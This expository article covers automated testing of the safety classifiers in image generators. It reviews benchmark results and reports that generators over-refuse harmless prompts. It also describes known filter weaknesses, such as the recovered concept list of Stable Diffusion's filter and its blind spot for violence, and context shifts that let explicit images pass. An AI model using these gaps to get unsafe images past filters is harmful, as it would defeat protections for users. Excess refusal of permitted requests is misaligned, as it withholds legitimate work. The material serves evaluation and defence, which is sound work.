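# Automated search for failure regions in the safety classifiers of image generators

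## What an image generator's safety filter does and how it can fail

Image generators such as ChatGPT Images, Google's Imagen and Stable Diffusion turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. The companies that run them forbid some content, chiefly sexual, violent or otherwise disturbing images, usually labelled NSFW ("not safe for work"). They enforce these rules with a safety filter, which blocks prompts or images that break them. The most relevant component here is the image safety classifier, a model that scores a finished image as safe or unsafe before the user sees it.

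These classifiers pass some harmful images and block some harmless ones. The errors often cluster in particular kinds of image, and a person checking test images by hand will find some clusters and miss others. Researchers have therefore built programs that search for these clusters by writing prompts, generating images and editing them.

Small error rates matter because image generators make so many pictures. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make four billion pictures a week with its tools. At that volume, a classifier that wrongly withheld one picture in a thousand would withhold four million a week.

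### One request, from prompt to picture

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a typical chain of checks. A language model first compares the user's typed request with the policy, the written rules that define which images are unsafe, and refuses the request if it breaks them. If the request passes, it goes to the image system, where a monitor that handles both text and pictures checks the prompt again, along with any photograph the user has uploaded for editing. The generator then makes the picture, and the same monitor checks it before the system either shows it to the user or blocks it.

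Google's system has similar stopping points. According to Google Cloud, the image model may decline in words, a filter may block the prompt, or a filter may block the finished picture, and the software reports a different status in each case. These statuses matter to anyone who wants to measure the image check alone. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* gives the example of a developer who asks for four pictures and gets two back. The reply leaves out the two blocked pictures unless the developer has asked for reasons.

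End-to-end figures do not show this distinction either. OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce forbidden images through the whole system. For one of the two models behind the product, 77.0% of prompts ended in a safe picture, 21.9% in a block, and 1.09% in an unsafe picture that the filter would have let through. OpenAI warns that such prompts are not typical of real traffic and that its automated labels may contain errors. The card also does not divide the blocks between the prompt checks and the image check, so readers cannot calculate how often the image check misses an unsafe picture it receives. A tester has to run the classifier directly on pictures to measure that rate.

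### How a picture becomes a score

Conventional classifiers have two parts, as Qu, Shen and colleagues explain in *UnsafeBench* (2024). A feature extractor turns the picture into a list of numbers that summarises its content. Many classifiers use CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in a shared numerical space, for this step. A smaller component, the head, then maps the list to a verdict. In a simple version, the head multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Q16, a widely used classifier, instead stores one reference vector for acceptable content and one for objectionable content, and assigns the picture to the category whose vector is nearer.

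Many recent classifiers start from a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images and text together and answers in text. Google's ShieldGemma Team (2025), in *ShieldGemma 2*, described one such classifier in enough detail to follow the arithmetic. The input is the picture, a written policy, and a question asking whether the picture violates that policy. The answer has to start with "Yes" or "No". Before a language model emits a word it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the classifier reads off the log likelihoods of those two, LL(Yes) and LL(No). The score is

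s = [exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α] / [exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α]

With T = 1 and α = 0, the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Raising either T or α makes the score less confident by moving it towards one half. Setting α to 0.1, for example, lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.70.

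Either kind of classifier needs a threshold, the score at or above which the filter blocks. Operators can adjust it, since a children's education site and a medical publisher will tolerate different risks. Google, for example, lets Imagen customers choose how aggressively to filter. The score usually expresses confidence that a picture breaks a rule, not how bad the picture would be. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, which covers the company's text models, describes separate scores for the probability and severity of harm, so a response can rank low on one and high on the other.

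A VLM classifier takes the policy as part of its input, so its verdict can change with the policy, without retraining. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) trained *LlavaGuard* for this by taking pictures labelled "unsafe", rewriting the policy to permit the relevant category, and changing the label to "safe". Their motivating example is cannabis, which some countries allow and others ban. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also lets users add new categories in the prompt, whereas an older classifier with a fixed list would need retraining. A claim that a classifier got a picture wrong therefore needs to specify the policy.

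LlavaGuard returns a rating, a category and a written rationale. A rating of safe or unsafe is enough to run a filter, but it is less useful to a search program than a score, because it doesn't show how narrowly a picture passed.

### Misses, false alarms and the correct label

The generator is a function G that takes a prompt p and a random seed z and returns an image x = G(p, z). The seed is a number that fixes the random starting point, so one prompt can yield many different images with different seeds. The classifier gives the image a score s(x), and the filter blocks it if s(x) ≥ t, where t is the threshold. Under the policy, the correct label y(x) is 1 for an unsafe image and 0 for a safe one.

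- A **miss**, or false negative, is an image with y(x) = 1 and s(x) < t: unsafe, and passed.
- A **false alarm**, or false positive, is an image with y(x) = 0 and s(x) ≥ t: safe, and blocked.

Recall is the share of unsafe images that the filter blocks, so the miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of blocked images that are unsafe. Raising t can only reduce false alarms and add misses, and lowering it does the reverse. A filter that blocked every image would have perfect recall but be useless. *ShieldGemma 2* reports that GPT-4o mini had 100% recall and 40.2% precision on Google's violence test, so it flagged every unsafe image, but most of the images it flagged were safe.

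Precision also depends on how common unsafe images are, so a figure measured on a test set may not hold for a live product. Suppose a classifier blocks 90% of unsafe images and 2% of safe ones. Among 10,000 images of which 100 are unsafe, it blocks 90 unsafe images and 198 safe ones, for a precision of about 31%. If half of the 10,000 are unsafe, the same classifier at the same threshold has a precision of about 98%. Recall and the false positive rate (the share of safe images blocked) depend on the kinds of image in the test, but not directly on the proportion that are unsafe.

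All of these quantities depend on y(x), the correct label for an image, which can't be measured directly and has to come from a judge, either a person or a model. For UnsafeBench, two of the researchers independently labelled each of 12,932 images, and a third broke ties. Their agreement was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Qu and colleagues call that moderate, and they set aside 2,786 images as neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. When Google's team later relabelled part of the collection under its own policies, the number of unsafe images fell sharply. Some apparent misses are therefore disagreements about the rules, and a search that targets borderline images will find more of these than a random sample would.

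### What counts as a failure region

A failure region is a describable set of images in which the classifier errs much more often than it does overall. The idea comes from work on other image classifiers, where it is usually called an "error slice". Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, define an error slice for medical images as a coherent subset whose members share an attribute, such as the angle of an X-ray, and whose error rate far exceeds that of comparable images without the attribute. *What could go wrong?* (2024) defines a sentence as describing a failure mode if performance on the images it fits is below the average over all images by more than a user-set margin β.

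Under the second definition, a set R of images that fit some description is a failure region for misses when m(R) − m > β. Here m(R) is the probability that an unsafe image in R scores below t, and m is the miss rate over all unsafe images in the test. For false alarms, the definition instead compares the rates at which the filter blocks safe images in R and in the whole test. Choosing β and the test images that determine the average requires judgement.

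The hard part of finding a failure region is describing it. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) points out that anyone can get a group with a very high error rate by collecting the images a model got wrong. Such a group doesn't help predict whether the model will get the next image wrong. A single unsafe image that passes the filter has the same weakness, because it might come from a region where most unsafe images pass or it might be a fluke. To find out, one can keep the description, change the seed and generate fifty more images. If thirty of the fifty unsafe results pass, the description has picked out a systematic failure, but if only one passes, it probably has not.

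A tiny pixel-level perturbation causes a different kind of error. An attacker adds a faint pattern to one picture, often calculated from the classifier's internal workings, which changes the classifier's score although the scene looks the same to a person. The description of the scene does not explain the error, and an ordinary prompt would be very unlikely to produce the pattern. Qu and colleagues measure the two weaknesses separately, as "effectiveness" on unaltered images and "robustness" to perturbations. A failure region belongs with effectiveness, since ordinary users can encounter one by accident.

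Whether a search can find a failure region depends on whether its descriptions can express what the failures have in common. Liu and colleagues tested this by planting failures. In one experiment, they trained classifiers to detect enlarged hearts but included very few side-view X-rays of patients with the condition, then checked whether their method would identify the side view as the problem. They scored it by the share of ten top-ranked images in the discovered group that had the planted attribute. Using the images alone, the method averaged 0.62. Using the scan's metadata, which records the viewing angle, it averaged 0.91. But in another experiment, where the planted fault was mislabelled training data, using metadata alone, it averaged only 0.36, well below the 0.67 of a baseline with no grouping. Descriptions that work well for one kind of failure can therefore work poorly for another,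 and nobody knows in advance which kind is present.

### The four parts of an automated search

Every automated search of this kind needs a space of candidates, a way to produce them, a judge, and a rule for choosing the next test. The data pipeline behind ShieldGemma 2 illustrates the first three. Its space is a set of branching lists covering topic, social context, region and artistic style. The pipeline combines entries from these lists into a prompt, and an Imagen model generates an image from it. The judge is Gemini, a larger Google model, which is given the policy and labels the result. For borderline cases, the team also used a simple selection rule, looking for image prompts on which an earlier classifier, ShieldGemma 1, disagreed with a Gemini-based judge.

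The clearest formal treatment of how to choose which items to test next is *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), which predates modern image generators. It presents a method for finding cases where a classifier is confident and wrong. The method has no access to the classifier's internals. It uses only the predicted label and confidence score for each item, plus an "oracle" that reveals the true label a limited number of times. It groups items with similar features and scores, attaches a short description to each group, and decides after every answer which group to sample next.

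One test of the method used a classifier trained only on black dogs and non-black cats, which therefore tended to label pale dogs as cats. The method queried many white chihuahuas and brown dogs but few white cats, which the classifier mostly got right. It stopped querying chihuahuas only when the pool had none left. An image generator doesn't have this limit, because a new seed always gives another picture.

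Lakkaraju and colleagues state that this works only if errors cluster and the available features can tell the clusters apart. If errors are spread evenly across the groups, no rule for choosing groups can beat picking them at random.

### Exploration and exploitation with 400 images

The rule for choosing tests has to balance exploration and exploitation because the number of tests is limited. Exploration tests many kinds of image to learn where errors occur, while exploitation runs more tests where errors have already turned up.

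Suppose there are 20 equally common types of scene, and a tester can run at most 400 unsafe images through the classifier. The classifier misses 30% of the unsafe images in one type and 2% in each of the other 19, but the tester doesn't know these rates. If the tester divides the images evenly, each type gets 20. On average, the classifier then misses 20 × 0.30 = 6 images in the worst type and 19 × 20 × 0.02 = 7.6 in the others, for a total of 13.6.

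Now suppose the tester first runs ten images of each type, which uses half the budget and finds 6.8 misses on average, and then uses the remaining 200 images on the type that had the most misses. If that is the bad type, the second stage adds 200 × 0.30 = 60 misses on average. The expected total is then 66.8, nearly five times as many from the same number of images.

The two-stage plan depends on the tester picking the bad type after the first stage. Ten images of the bad type produce no misses with probability 0.7^10, about 2.8%, in which case the worst region appears to have no failures. More commonly, in about a quarter of runs, at least one ordinary type shows two or more misses by chance and can tie with or beat the bad type. With ties broken at random, the tester picks the bad type about 84% of the time. A wrong pick leaves an expected total of about 11 misses, fewer than testing all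 types equally would find. Averaged over right and wrong picks, the two-stage plan still finds about 58 misses.

The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) calls this plan "Explore-then-Commit", and shows that too short a first stage raises the chance of committing to the wrong option. The same example with other first stages makes the trade visible:

| Images per type in the first stage | Images left for the worst-looking type | Expected misses if that type is the bad one | Chance that the bad type shows no miss in the first stage |
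|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 93.4 | 16.8% |
| 10 | 200 | 66.8 | 2.8% |
| 15 | 100 | 40.2 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 0 | 13.6 (even spending) | 0.1% |

A tester who knew the miss rates could pick the best row, but then there would be nothing left to search for.

Other rules never settle on one group. The family that Lakkaraju and colleagues adapted scores each group by its average success so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, then tests the group with the highest score. The standard bonus is √(2 ln N / n), where N is the number of tests so far and n is the number spent on that group. A group's bonus shrinks when it is tested and grows while other groups are tested, so a type that looked safe after ten images eventually gets another turn. This retesting uses up much of a small budget. By rough calculation, the formula would put only about 45 of the 400 images into the bad type and find some 20 misses.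 It works better in longer searches or with a smaller bonus.

Counting misses also rewards a tester for finding the same failure repeatedly. In the example, all 60 misses from the second stage come from one type, so they don't show whether another type fails 10% of the time. They also don't give the classifier's general miss rate, which is 3.4% across the 20 types. The successful two-stage search records misses on 66.8 of 400 images, or 16.7%, and this figure needs correcting for how the search selected types.

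## What fixed test sets show about safety filters

The simplest way to measure a safety classifier is to collect images, have people label them, and count the classifier's errors. The tester chooses all the images in advance, so no result affects which image comes next. Fixed tests have already exposed large errors, and a search program is worth running only if it finds errors they miss.

### The 2022 audit of Stable Diffusion's filter

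Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022 with a safety filter but no explanation of what it blocked. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) used the code to work out what the filter blocked.

For each finished picture x, the filter uses CLIP to compute a vector f(x) and compares it with 17 stored vectors, c₁ to c₁₇, each standing for a forbidden concept. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The filter blacks out the picture if

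cos(f(x), cᵢ) > tᵢ for any i from 1 to 17

where tᵢ is that concept's own threshold. Three more vectors represent "special care" concepts. If a picture comes close to one of these, the filter lowers the other 17 thresholds and so blocks more.

The code contained the vectors but not the words they encoded. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by running a long list of candidates through CLIP and looking for matches. They identified 15 of the 17 exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, and the three special care concepts were depictions of children. None concerned violence or gore, and the filter did not stop the team from generating violent images.

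This is a gap in coverage because the filter had no concept to compare violent pictures with, so no choice of thresholds would have made it detect violence. A tester can easily find such a gap without any search, by running ten images from each category of the policy and seeing all ten pass in one category.

Errors at the boundary of a covered category are harder to find. The filter covered sexual content, but it compared the whole picture with each concept, so a lot of unrelated detail could move the picture's vector away from the concept and let an explicit picture through. This is an example of context shift, a change in the harmless parts of an image that alters the verdict while the unsafe part remains. About half of the pictures of one such scene passed. The filter also raised false alarms that testing one category at a time would miss. It blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald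 Trump in swimwear, but none when the team substituted Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman.

### Eight classifiers on UnsafeBench

Qu and colleagues built UnsafeBench to compare classifiers across a whole policy. They turned 11 categories from an OpenAI content policy into 158 search keywords and used these to collect web images from LAION-5B, a public dataset of captioned images, and AI-generated images from Lexica, an online gallery filled mostly by Stable Diffusion. They excluded images they could not label as safe or unsafe, which left 10,146 images, 5,060 from the web (1,832 unsafe) and 5,086 AI-generated (2,216 unsafe).

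The five conventional classifiers were Q16, MultiHeaded, NSFW_Detector, NudeNet and SD_Filter, which is Stable Diffusion's own filter. The other three used the VLMs LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V. For every image, the team asked each VLM the question in three different wordings and took the majority answer.

The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). A perfect classifier scores 1, and a low P or R lowers the score. A dash means the classifier was not designed for the category.

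| Category | Q16 | MultiHeaded | SD_Filter | NSFW_Detector | NudeNet | LLaVA | InstructBLIP | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.533 | 0.292 | – | – | – | 0.210 | 0.270 | 0.423 |
| Harassment | 0.475 | – | – | 0.449 | – | 0.189 | 0.368 | 0.681 |
| Violence | 0.648 | 0.426 | – | – | – | 0.550 | 0.615 | 0.738 |
| Self-harm | 0.483 | – | – | – | – | 0.590 | 0.333 | 0.590 |
| Sexual | – | 0.757 | 0.785 | 0.738 | 0.624 | 0.780 | 0.777 | 0.847 |
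| Shocking | 0.784 | 0.749 | – | – | – | 0.800 | 0.697 | 0.839 |
| Illegal activity | 0.571 | – | – | – | – | 0.519 | 0.687 | 0.780 |
| Deception | 0.652 | – | – | – | – | 0.332 | 0.506 | 0.673 |
| Political | 0.482 | 0.600 | – | – | – | 0.266 | 0.660 | 0.780 |
| Health | 0.498 | – | – | – | – | 0.575 | 0.545 | 0.492 |
| Spam | – | – | – | – | – | 0.054 | 0.490 | 0.537 |

The dashes mark categories that a classifier does not cover. Three of the five conventional classifiers covered only one or two categories. Researchers often combine Q16 with NudeNet to fill Q16's gap on sexual content, and the pair scored 0.665 over the categories it covers. GPT-4V scored highest overall, at 0.709, but classifying a thousand images took about 50 minutes and cost about $20. Its score ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 depending on how the team worded the question.

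Hate has some of the lowest F1 scores in the table, partly because few of the images in that category are hateful. Qu and colleagues report that Q16 missed 30.6% of hateful images and blocked 16.6% of harmless ones, while GPT-4V missed 14.4% and blocked 42.5%. Together with the F1 scores, these rates imply that about 15% of the images in the category were hateful, a low share that reduces precision. If half had been hateful, both classifiers would have scored about 0.75, and Q16 would not have led. F1 scores are therefore a poor guide to which category a classifier handles worst, and a search should compare miss rates and false alarm rates instead.

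Fifty-eight hateful images passed both classifiers, including some that showed well-known neo-Nazi and antisemitic symbols. Errors shared by two very different models are a good place to start looking for a failure region.

### Why photographs are a poor guide to generated images

An image generator's filter sees only generated images, but many classifiers learned from images collected on the web. Splitting the UnsafeBench scores by source shows how much this matters:

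| Classifier | Trained on | Sexual, web | Sexual, generated | Violence, web | Violence, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | real-world images | – | – | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| NSFW_Detector | real-world images | 0.783 | 0.678 | – | – |
| NudeNet | real-world images | 0.650 | 0.596 | – | – |
| SD_Filter | not stated | 0.833 | 0.727 | – | – |
| MultiHeaded | generated images | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.247 | 0.533 |
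| LLaVA | general data | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.413 | 0.632 |
| InstructBLIP | general data | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.606 | 0.629 |
| GPT-4V | general data | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.774 | 0.712 |

The three classifiers trained on real-world images all did worse on generated ones, while MultiHeaded, which was trained on generated images, did better on them. Generated images are therefore not harder to classify in general, but they differ from the images some of the classifiers were trained on.

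To identify the difference, the team clustered the misclassified images by their CLIP vectors and looked at the image nearest the centre of each cluster. The generated ones repeatedly showed unsafe content in the style of a painting or drawing, or several small pictures arranged in a grid. A classifier trained on photographs has had few examples of either to learn from.

The team then tested this directly with web photographs that the classifiers had labelled correctly. They made painted versions at several strengths and grids of several sizes, then discarded any version whose content had changed, which left 17 originals and 153 variations. Accuracy generally fell with stronger painted styles and larger grids. Because the classifiers had labelled every original correctly, almost any alteration would have lowered the average. The steady decline is therefore better evidence than the drop itself,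 though 17 originals is a small sample. Whether some of these results count as misses also depends on the policy. Qu and colleagues judged content regardless of style, but another policy might make an exception for art.

The gap may be smaller for current commercial systems. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) sent UnsafeBench images to the image editors of Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT Image with a range of editing requests. The share of requests each system allowed differed by less than two percentage points between human-made and AI-generated images. But these systems decided mostly on the wording of the request, so the test provides little evidence about their image classifiers.

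### Three moderation services in October 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*. They used a language model to turn news captions into requests for five kinds of harmful image, then ran the requests and the original captions through five open image generators with the external safety filters switched off. Eight people rated a sample of 1,500 images, 250 for each kind of harm and 250 for the original captions. Each image received at least four ratings, from "no" harm to "extreme". Agreement between raters was above 0.80 for sexual content, violence and self-harm, and about 0.6 for stereotypes and hate speech. UnsafeBench's labellers reached 0.47 on the same measure.

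The team then gave the same images to OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon's Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma. With no prompt check in the way, the results measure the image check alone. Each cell gives precision and then recall, in percent, at a threshold of 0.5:

| Category | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 98.2 / 30.4 | 64.7 / 70.7 | 10.0 / 20.1 |
| Violence and gore | 93.4 / 68.6 | 93.7 / 63.4 | 59.3 / 37.2 |
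| Self-harm | 93.3 / 14.9 | 17.5 / 64.9 | 9.4 / 58.5 |
| Hate speech | 3.5 / 4.3 | 100.0 / 6.8 | 22.4 / 56.0 |
| Stereotypes | 5.2 / 8.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 9.9 / 31.7 |

ShieldGemma's recall on violence was 37.2%, so it missed nearly two thirds of the violent images. A search has to find kinds of violent images that it misses more often than this baseline. A kind that it misses 60% of the time would not be a discovery, because it misses about that share of violent images overall.

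Some of the misses come from a badly placed threshold. Giakoumoglou and colleagues also report the AUC, the probability that a random unsafe image gets a higher score than a random safe one, where 0.5 is chance. OpenAI's service had an AUC of 0.95 on self-harm and 0.92 on sexual content, so it ranked the images well, and a lower threshold would have caught many more of the unsafe ones. On stereotypes, all three services had AUCs between 0.46 and 0.49, so no threshold would help. OpenAI's service and ShieldGemma have no category for stereotypes, so this is a coverage gap like the one in Stable Diffusion's filter. ShieldGemma's AUC of 0.50 on sexual content is harder to explain, because Google trained it to detect such content. The way Giakoumoglou's team set it up may be part of the reason.

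The study also counted images with only "mild" harm as unsafe, so some of the misses may be disagreements about the policy.

The same data point to a possible failure region that the study did not set out to find. On the prompts for gore, raters judged 96% of the sampled images from the generator Juggernaut-XL to be violent, and 98% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5. In the full set of images, OpenAI's service flagged 76.8% of Juggernaut-XL's but only 33.2% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's, while Rekognition flagged about 76% for both. The comparison is rough because the human figures rest on 50 images per generator, but it suggests that OpenAI's miss rate depends heavily on which generator made the picture, which a single average recall for violence hides.

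*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) reports a better figure for OpenAI's service, which matched human labels on 89.2% of 400 generated images, compared with 73.5% for a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion and 59.0% for Stable Diffusion's filter. Agreement includes correct verdicts on safe images, so it can be high even when recall is low. In the October study, about 12% of the images were sexual. OpenAI's service caught 30.4% of those and raised almost no false alarms, so it would have agreed with the raters on about 91% of all the images.

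### False alarms by gender, skin tone and age

Measuring false alarms is easier in one respect, because the tester needs only safe images. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran three classifiers on photographs of people from two public collections, Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) and MSCOCO. Annotators had recorded the apparent gender and skin tone of the people shown. The researchers treated every photograph as safe, so they counted every block as a false alarm. For comparison, they used 11,685 pictures without people.

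One of the three, CLIP-distance, is the Stable Diffusion filter from the 2022 audit. CLIP-classifier is a small network on top of CLIP, and NSFW-CNN is an older design that doesn't use CLIP. The table gives false alarm rates on GCC, the harder collection, in percent:

| Group | NSFW-CNN | CLIP-classifier | CLIP-distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No people (comparison set) | 0.4 | 0.01 | 1.1 |
| Women | 1.2 | 18.5 | 5.5 |
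| Men | 0.2 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 8.4 | 5.2 |
| Darker skin | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Age 0–14 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Age 15–29 | 0.9 | 12.3 | 6.8 |
| Age 30–64 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Age 65 and over | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.8 |

CLIP-classifier blocked photographs of women 28 times as often as photographs of men. On MSCOCO the gap was smaller, at 5.1% for women and 0.8% for men. Since the classifier's average on GCC was 7.5%, "photographs of women" counts as a failure region for false alarms. Stable Diffusion's filter blocked about 1.2% of photographs of each gender on MSCOCO.

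The results for skin tone and age need more caution. GCC had about eight times as many photographs of people with lighter skin as with darker skin, and only 223 of people aged 65 or over. The groups may also differ in clothing, pose or setting, any of which could trigger a classifier. To investigate this, Leu and colleagues mapped which parts of each picture most influenced the score. For CLIP-classifier, the most influential area was usually a woman's face, even when a man beside her showed much more skin. For Stable Diffusion's filter, it was sometimes a doughnut or a sausage. The maps make clothing a less likely explanation for CLIP-classifier's gender gap, but ruling it out would take pairs of pictures that differ in only one feature, like those in the SafetyPairs benchmark.

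The audit does not measure how often classifiers miss unsafe images, because the team decided not to collect any. A classifier that blocks nothing could therefore score well on it. All the pictures were real photographs, so the rates for generated images may differ.

### Over-blocking by whole image generators

Other tests measure how often an image generator refuses a harmless request. The largest is by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, who had a language model write 4,600 prompts that sound risky but are harmless. They kept only prompts that another model often refused, so the results show how generators handle difficult cases and not how often ordinary users get blocked. They ran a sample of 1,800 through five systems, along with 1,785 harmful prompts:

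| System | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Harmful prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, through ChatGPT | 51.7 | 76.3 |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9 | 54.6 |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1 | 48.6 |
| DALL-E 3, through the developer interface | 18.5 | 57.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Systems that gave safe responses to harmful prompts more often also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 across systems and categories. The trade-off isn't fixed, though, because through the developer interface, DALL-E 3 refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than Imagen 3.

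Two of the rows are about image classifiers in particular. Cheng and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 with the older type of filter, which compares images to a list of concepts. Even on harmful sexual prompts, it blocked only 16.5%. FLUX1.1-Pro, which relies on a check of the finished picture, refused 97.0% of harmful prompts about violence but also 86.5% of harmless ones. On illegal activities, it refused more of the harmless prompts (72.5%) than of the harmful ones (58.4%). A few of the refusals of harmless prompts may have been correct, since such prompts can still produce unsafe pictures.

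Yang and colleagues tested edits with no safety implications, such as adjusting the brightness. On safe UnsafeBench images, which often touch on risky themes, Gemini blocked 10.6% of these edits and GPT Image blocked 6.8%. On 200 everyday photographs, where the requests also included blurring sensitive details, the rates were 3.6% and 0.7%. The instructions were the same for every image, so at least part of the difference must come from the images. A safe image is more likely to be blocked if it resembles an unsafe one, so false alarms should cluster near the boundary of the policy.

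Refusals also vary by subject. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated images, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of all requests and 44.0% of those about race. Some of the refused prompts were neutral. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no picture for only 0.3% of requests. In *CuRe* (2025), a test of how well generators depict different cultures, DALL-E 3 produced a picture for 97.6% of requests about food but only 33.5% of those about people.

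None of these tests can show which part of the safety filter refused a request. *The Violation State* (2026) gives an extreme example of why that matters. After a copyright violation earlier in the chat, a multimodal chatbot refused 116 of 120 image requests, including all 30 requests for a coffee cup. It refused none of 40 requests in fresh chats. The conversation history caused the refusals, so a search that varied only the kind of image would never have found the cause.

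### Errors outside the set

A classifier's score on one fixed set is a weak guide to its score on the next. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, ran recent VLM-based classifiers on several sets, three of which consist of images to be judged on their own. The F1 scores, in percent, were:

| Classifier | HarmImageTest | LlavaGuard test set | SafeAtlas-Bench images |
|---|---|---|---|
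| LlavaGuard | 65.7 | 75.6 | 50.1 |
| LLaVAShield | 45.2 | 58.6 | 70.3 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (7B) | 62.4 | 67.1 | 63.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 49.5 | 43.0 | 27.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 26.4 | 18.3 | 25.9 |
| SafeAtlas Guard (8B) | 68.4 | 71.7 | 73.5 |

LlavaGuard scores 17 points higher than LLaVAShield on one test set and 20 points lower on another. LlavaGuard and the SafeAtlas models each score best on their own developers' test set. Some of this variation reflects different policies and shares of unsafe images, but each set also contains kinds of pictures that the others lack.

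The contents of a test set depend on how its makers collected it. UnsafeBench contains only images found using 158 keywords, and its generated half comes mostly from one family of generators. Yang and colleagues then narrowed it further by selecting the safe images with the lowest risk scores and the unsafe images with the highest. This made the labels more reliable but removed the borderline images that a classifier is most likely to misclassify.

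A fixed test set can also be too small to reveal a failure region. Suppose that 2% of all unsafe violent images belong to a failure region, and a test set has 50 violent images from each generator, as in the October study. The chance that one generator's 50 images include none from the region is 0.98^50, or about 36%. If they include exactly one and the classifier misses it, there is no second image from the region to check whether the miss was a fluke.

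## Bayesian optimisation over image descriptions

A tester who can generate more pictures of any kind must choose which descriptions to use. Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for such choices, fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses that model to select the next test.

In *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a classifier that detects dogs rather than a safety filter. Their paper is useful because it sets out the search loop explicitly, and because they tested every option in advance, so they could check what the search missed.

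### From attributes to batches of images

The team described each picture with five attributes: weather (four values), location (seven), time of day (two), the dog's colour (eight) and viewpoint (three). These give 4 × 7 × 2 × 8 × 3 = 1,344 combinations. Removing impossible ones, such as sunshine at night, left 1,032.

A sentence template turned each combination into a prompt, for example one for a blue dog seen from behind on a foggy night in the mountains. The team then generated images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 until they had 50 usable ones for each prompt. They used CLIP to compare each image with the prompts for all 1,032 combinations, and kept it only if its own prompt was the best match. Some combinations needed hundreds of attempts. Since every prompt asked for a dog, the failure rate was the share of the 50 images that the classifier labelled as something else.

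Each combination took about 12 minutes on one graphics processor, and the whole grid took about 200 hours. Adding a sixth attribute with ten values would multiply the total time by ten, to about 12 weeks.

Combinatorial testing is an older way to shrink such a grid. It selects a subset in which every combination of values for any n attributes appears at least once. With n = 2, at least one test shows a black dog at night and at least one shows a black dog in the snow, but there may be no black dog in the snow at night. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, used n = 3 to test how classifiers handle minivans, which cut 18,720 combinations to 1,230, with 16 images each. The method covers a grid fairly evenly but, as with a fixed test set, finding a weak spot early doesn't change which tests are run later.

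### The search loop

Bayesian optimisation does use the results as they arrive:

1. Test a few combinations chosen at random. Le Coz and colleagues used ten.
2. Fit a model, called the surrogate, that predicts the failure rate of each untested combination from its attributes.
3. Score every untested combination with an acquisition rule and test the one with the highest score.
4. Add the result to the data, refit the surrogate and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

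The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) explains in detail. For each untested point, the model gives a normal distribution whose mean μ is the predicted value and whose standard deviation σ is the uncertainty. The model assumes that similar points have correlated values, so each result also gives information about nearby points.

Suppose the model initially predicts a failure rate of 10% for every combination, with a standard deviation of 20 points. A test of one combination then gives a failure rate of 40%. For a similar combination, with a correlation of 0.8, the prediction rises to 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 34%, and the standard deviation falls to 20 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 12 points. For a very different combination, with a correlation of 0.2, the prediction rises only to 16%, and the standard deviation falls only to 19.6 points.

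The most common acquisition rule is expected improvement. Frazier derives it by imagining that the tester has one test left. Let f* be the highest failure rate found so far. The last test helps only if its result exceeds f*, and the benefit is the amount by which it does so. Averaging that benefit over the surrogate's distribution gives a formula, which *Bayesian Optimisation* (2025) states in this form:

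EI(x) = (μ − f*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − f*)/σ

Here φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the area under it to the left of z. The first term grows with the predicted failure rate and so favours exploitation, while the second grows with the uncertainty and so favours exploration.

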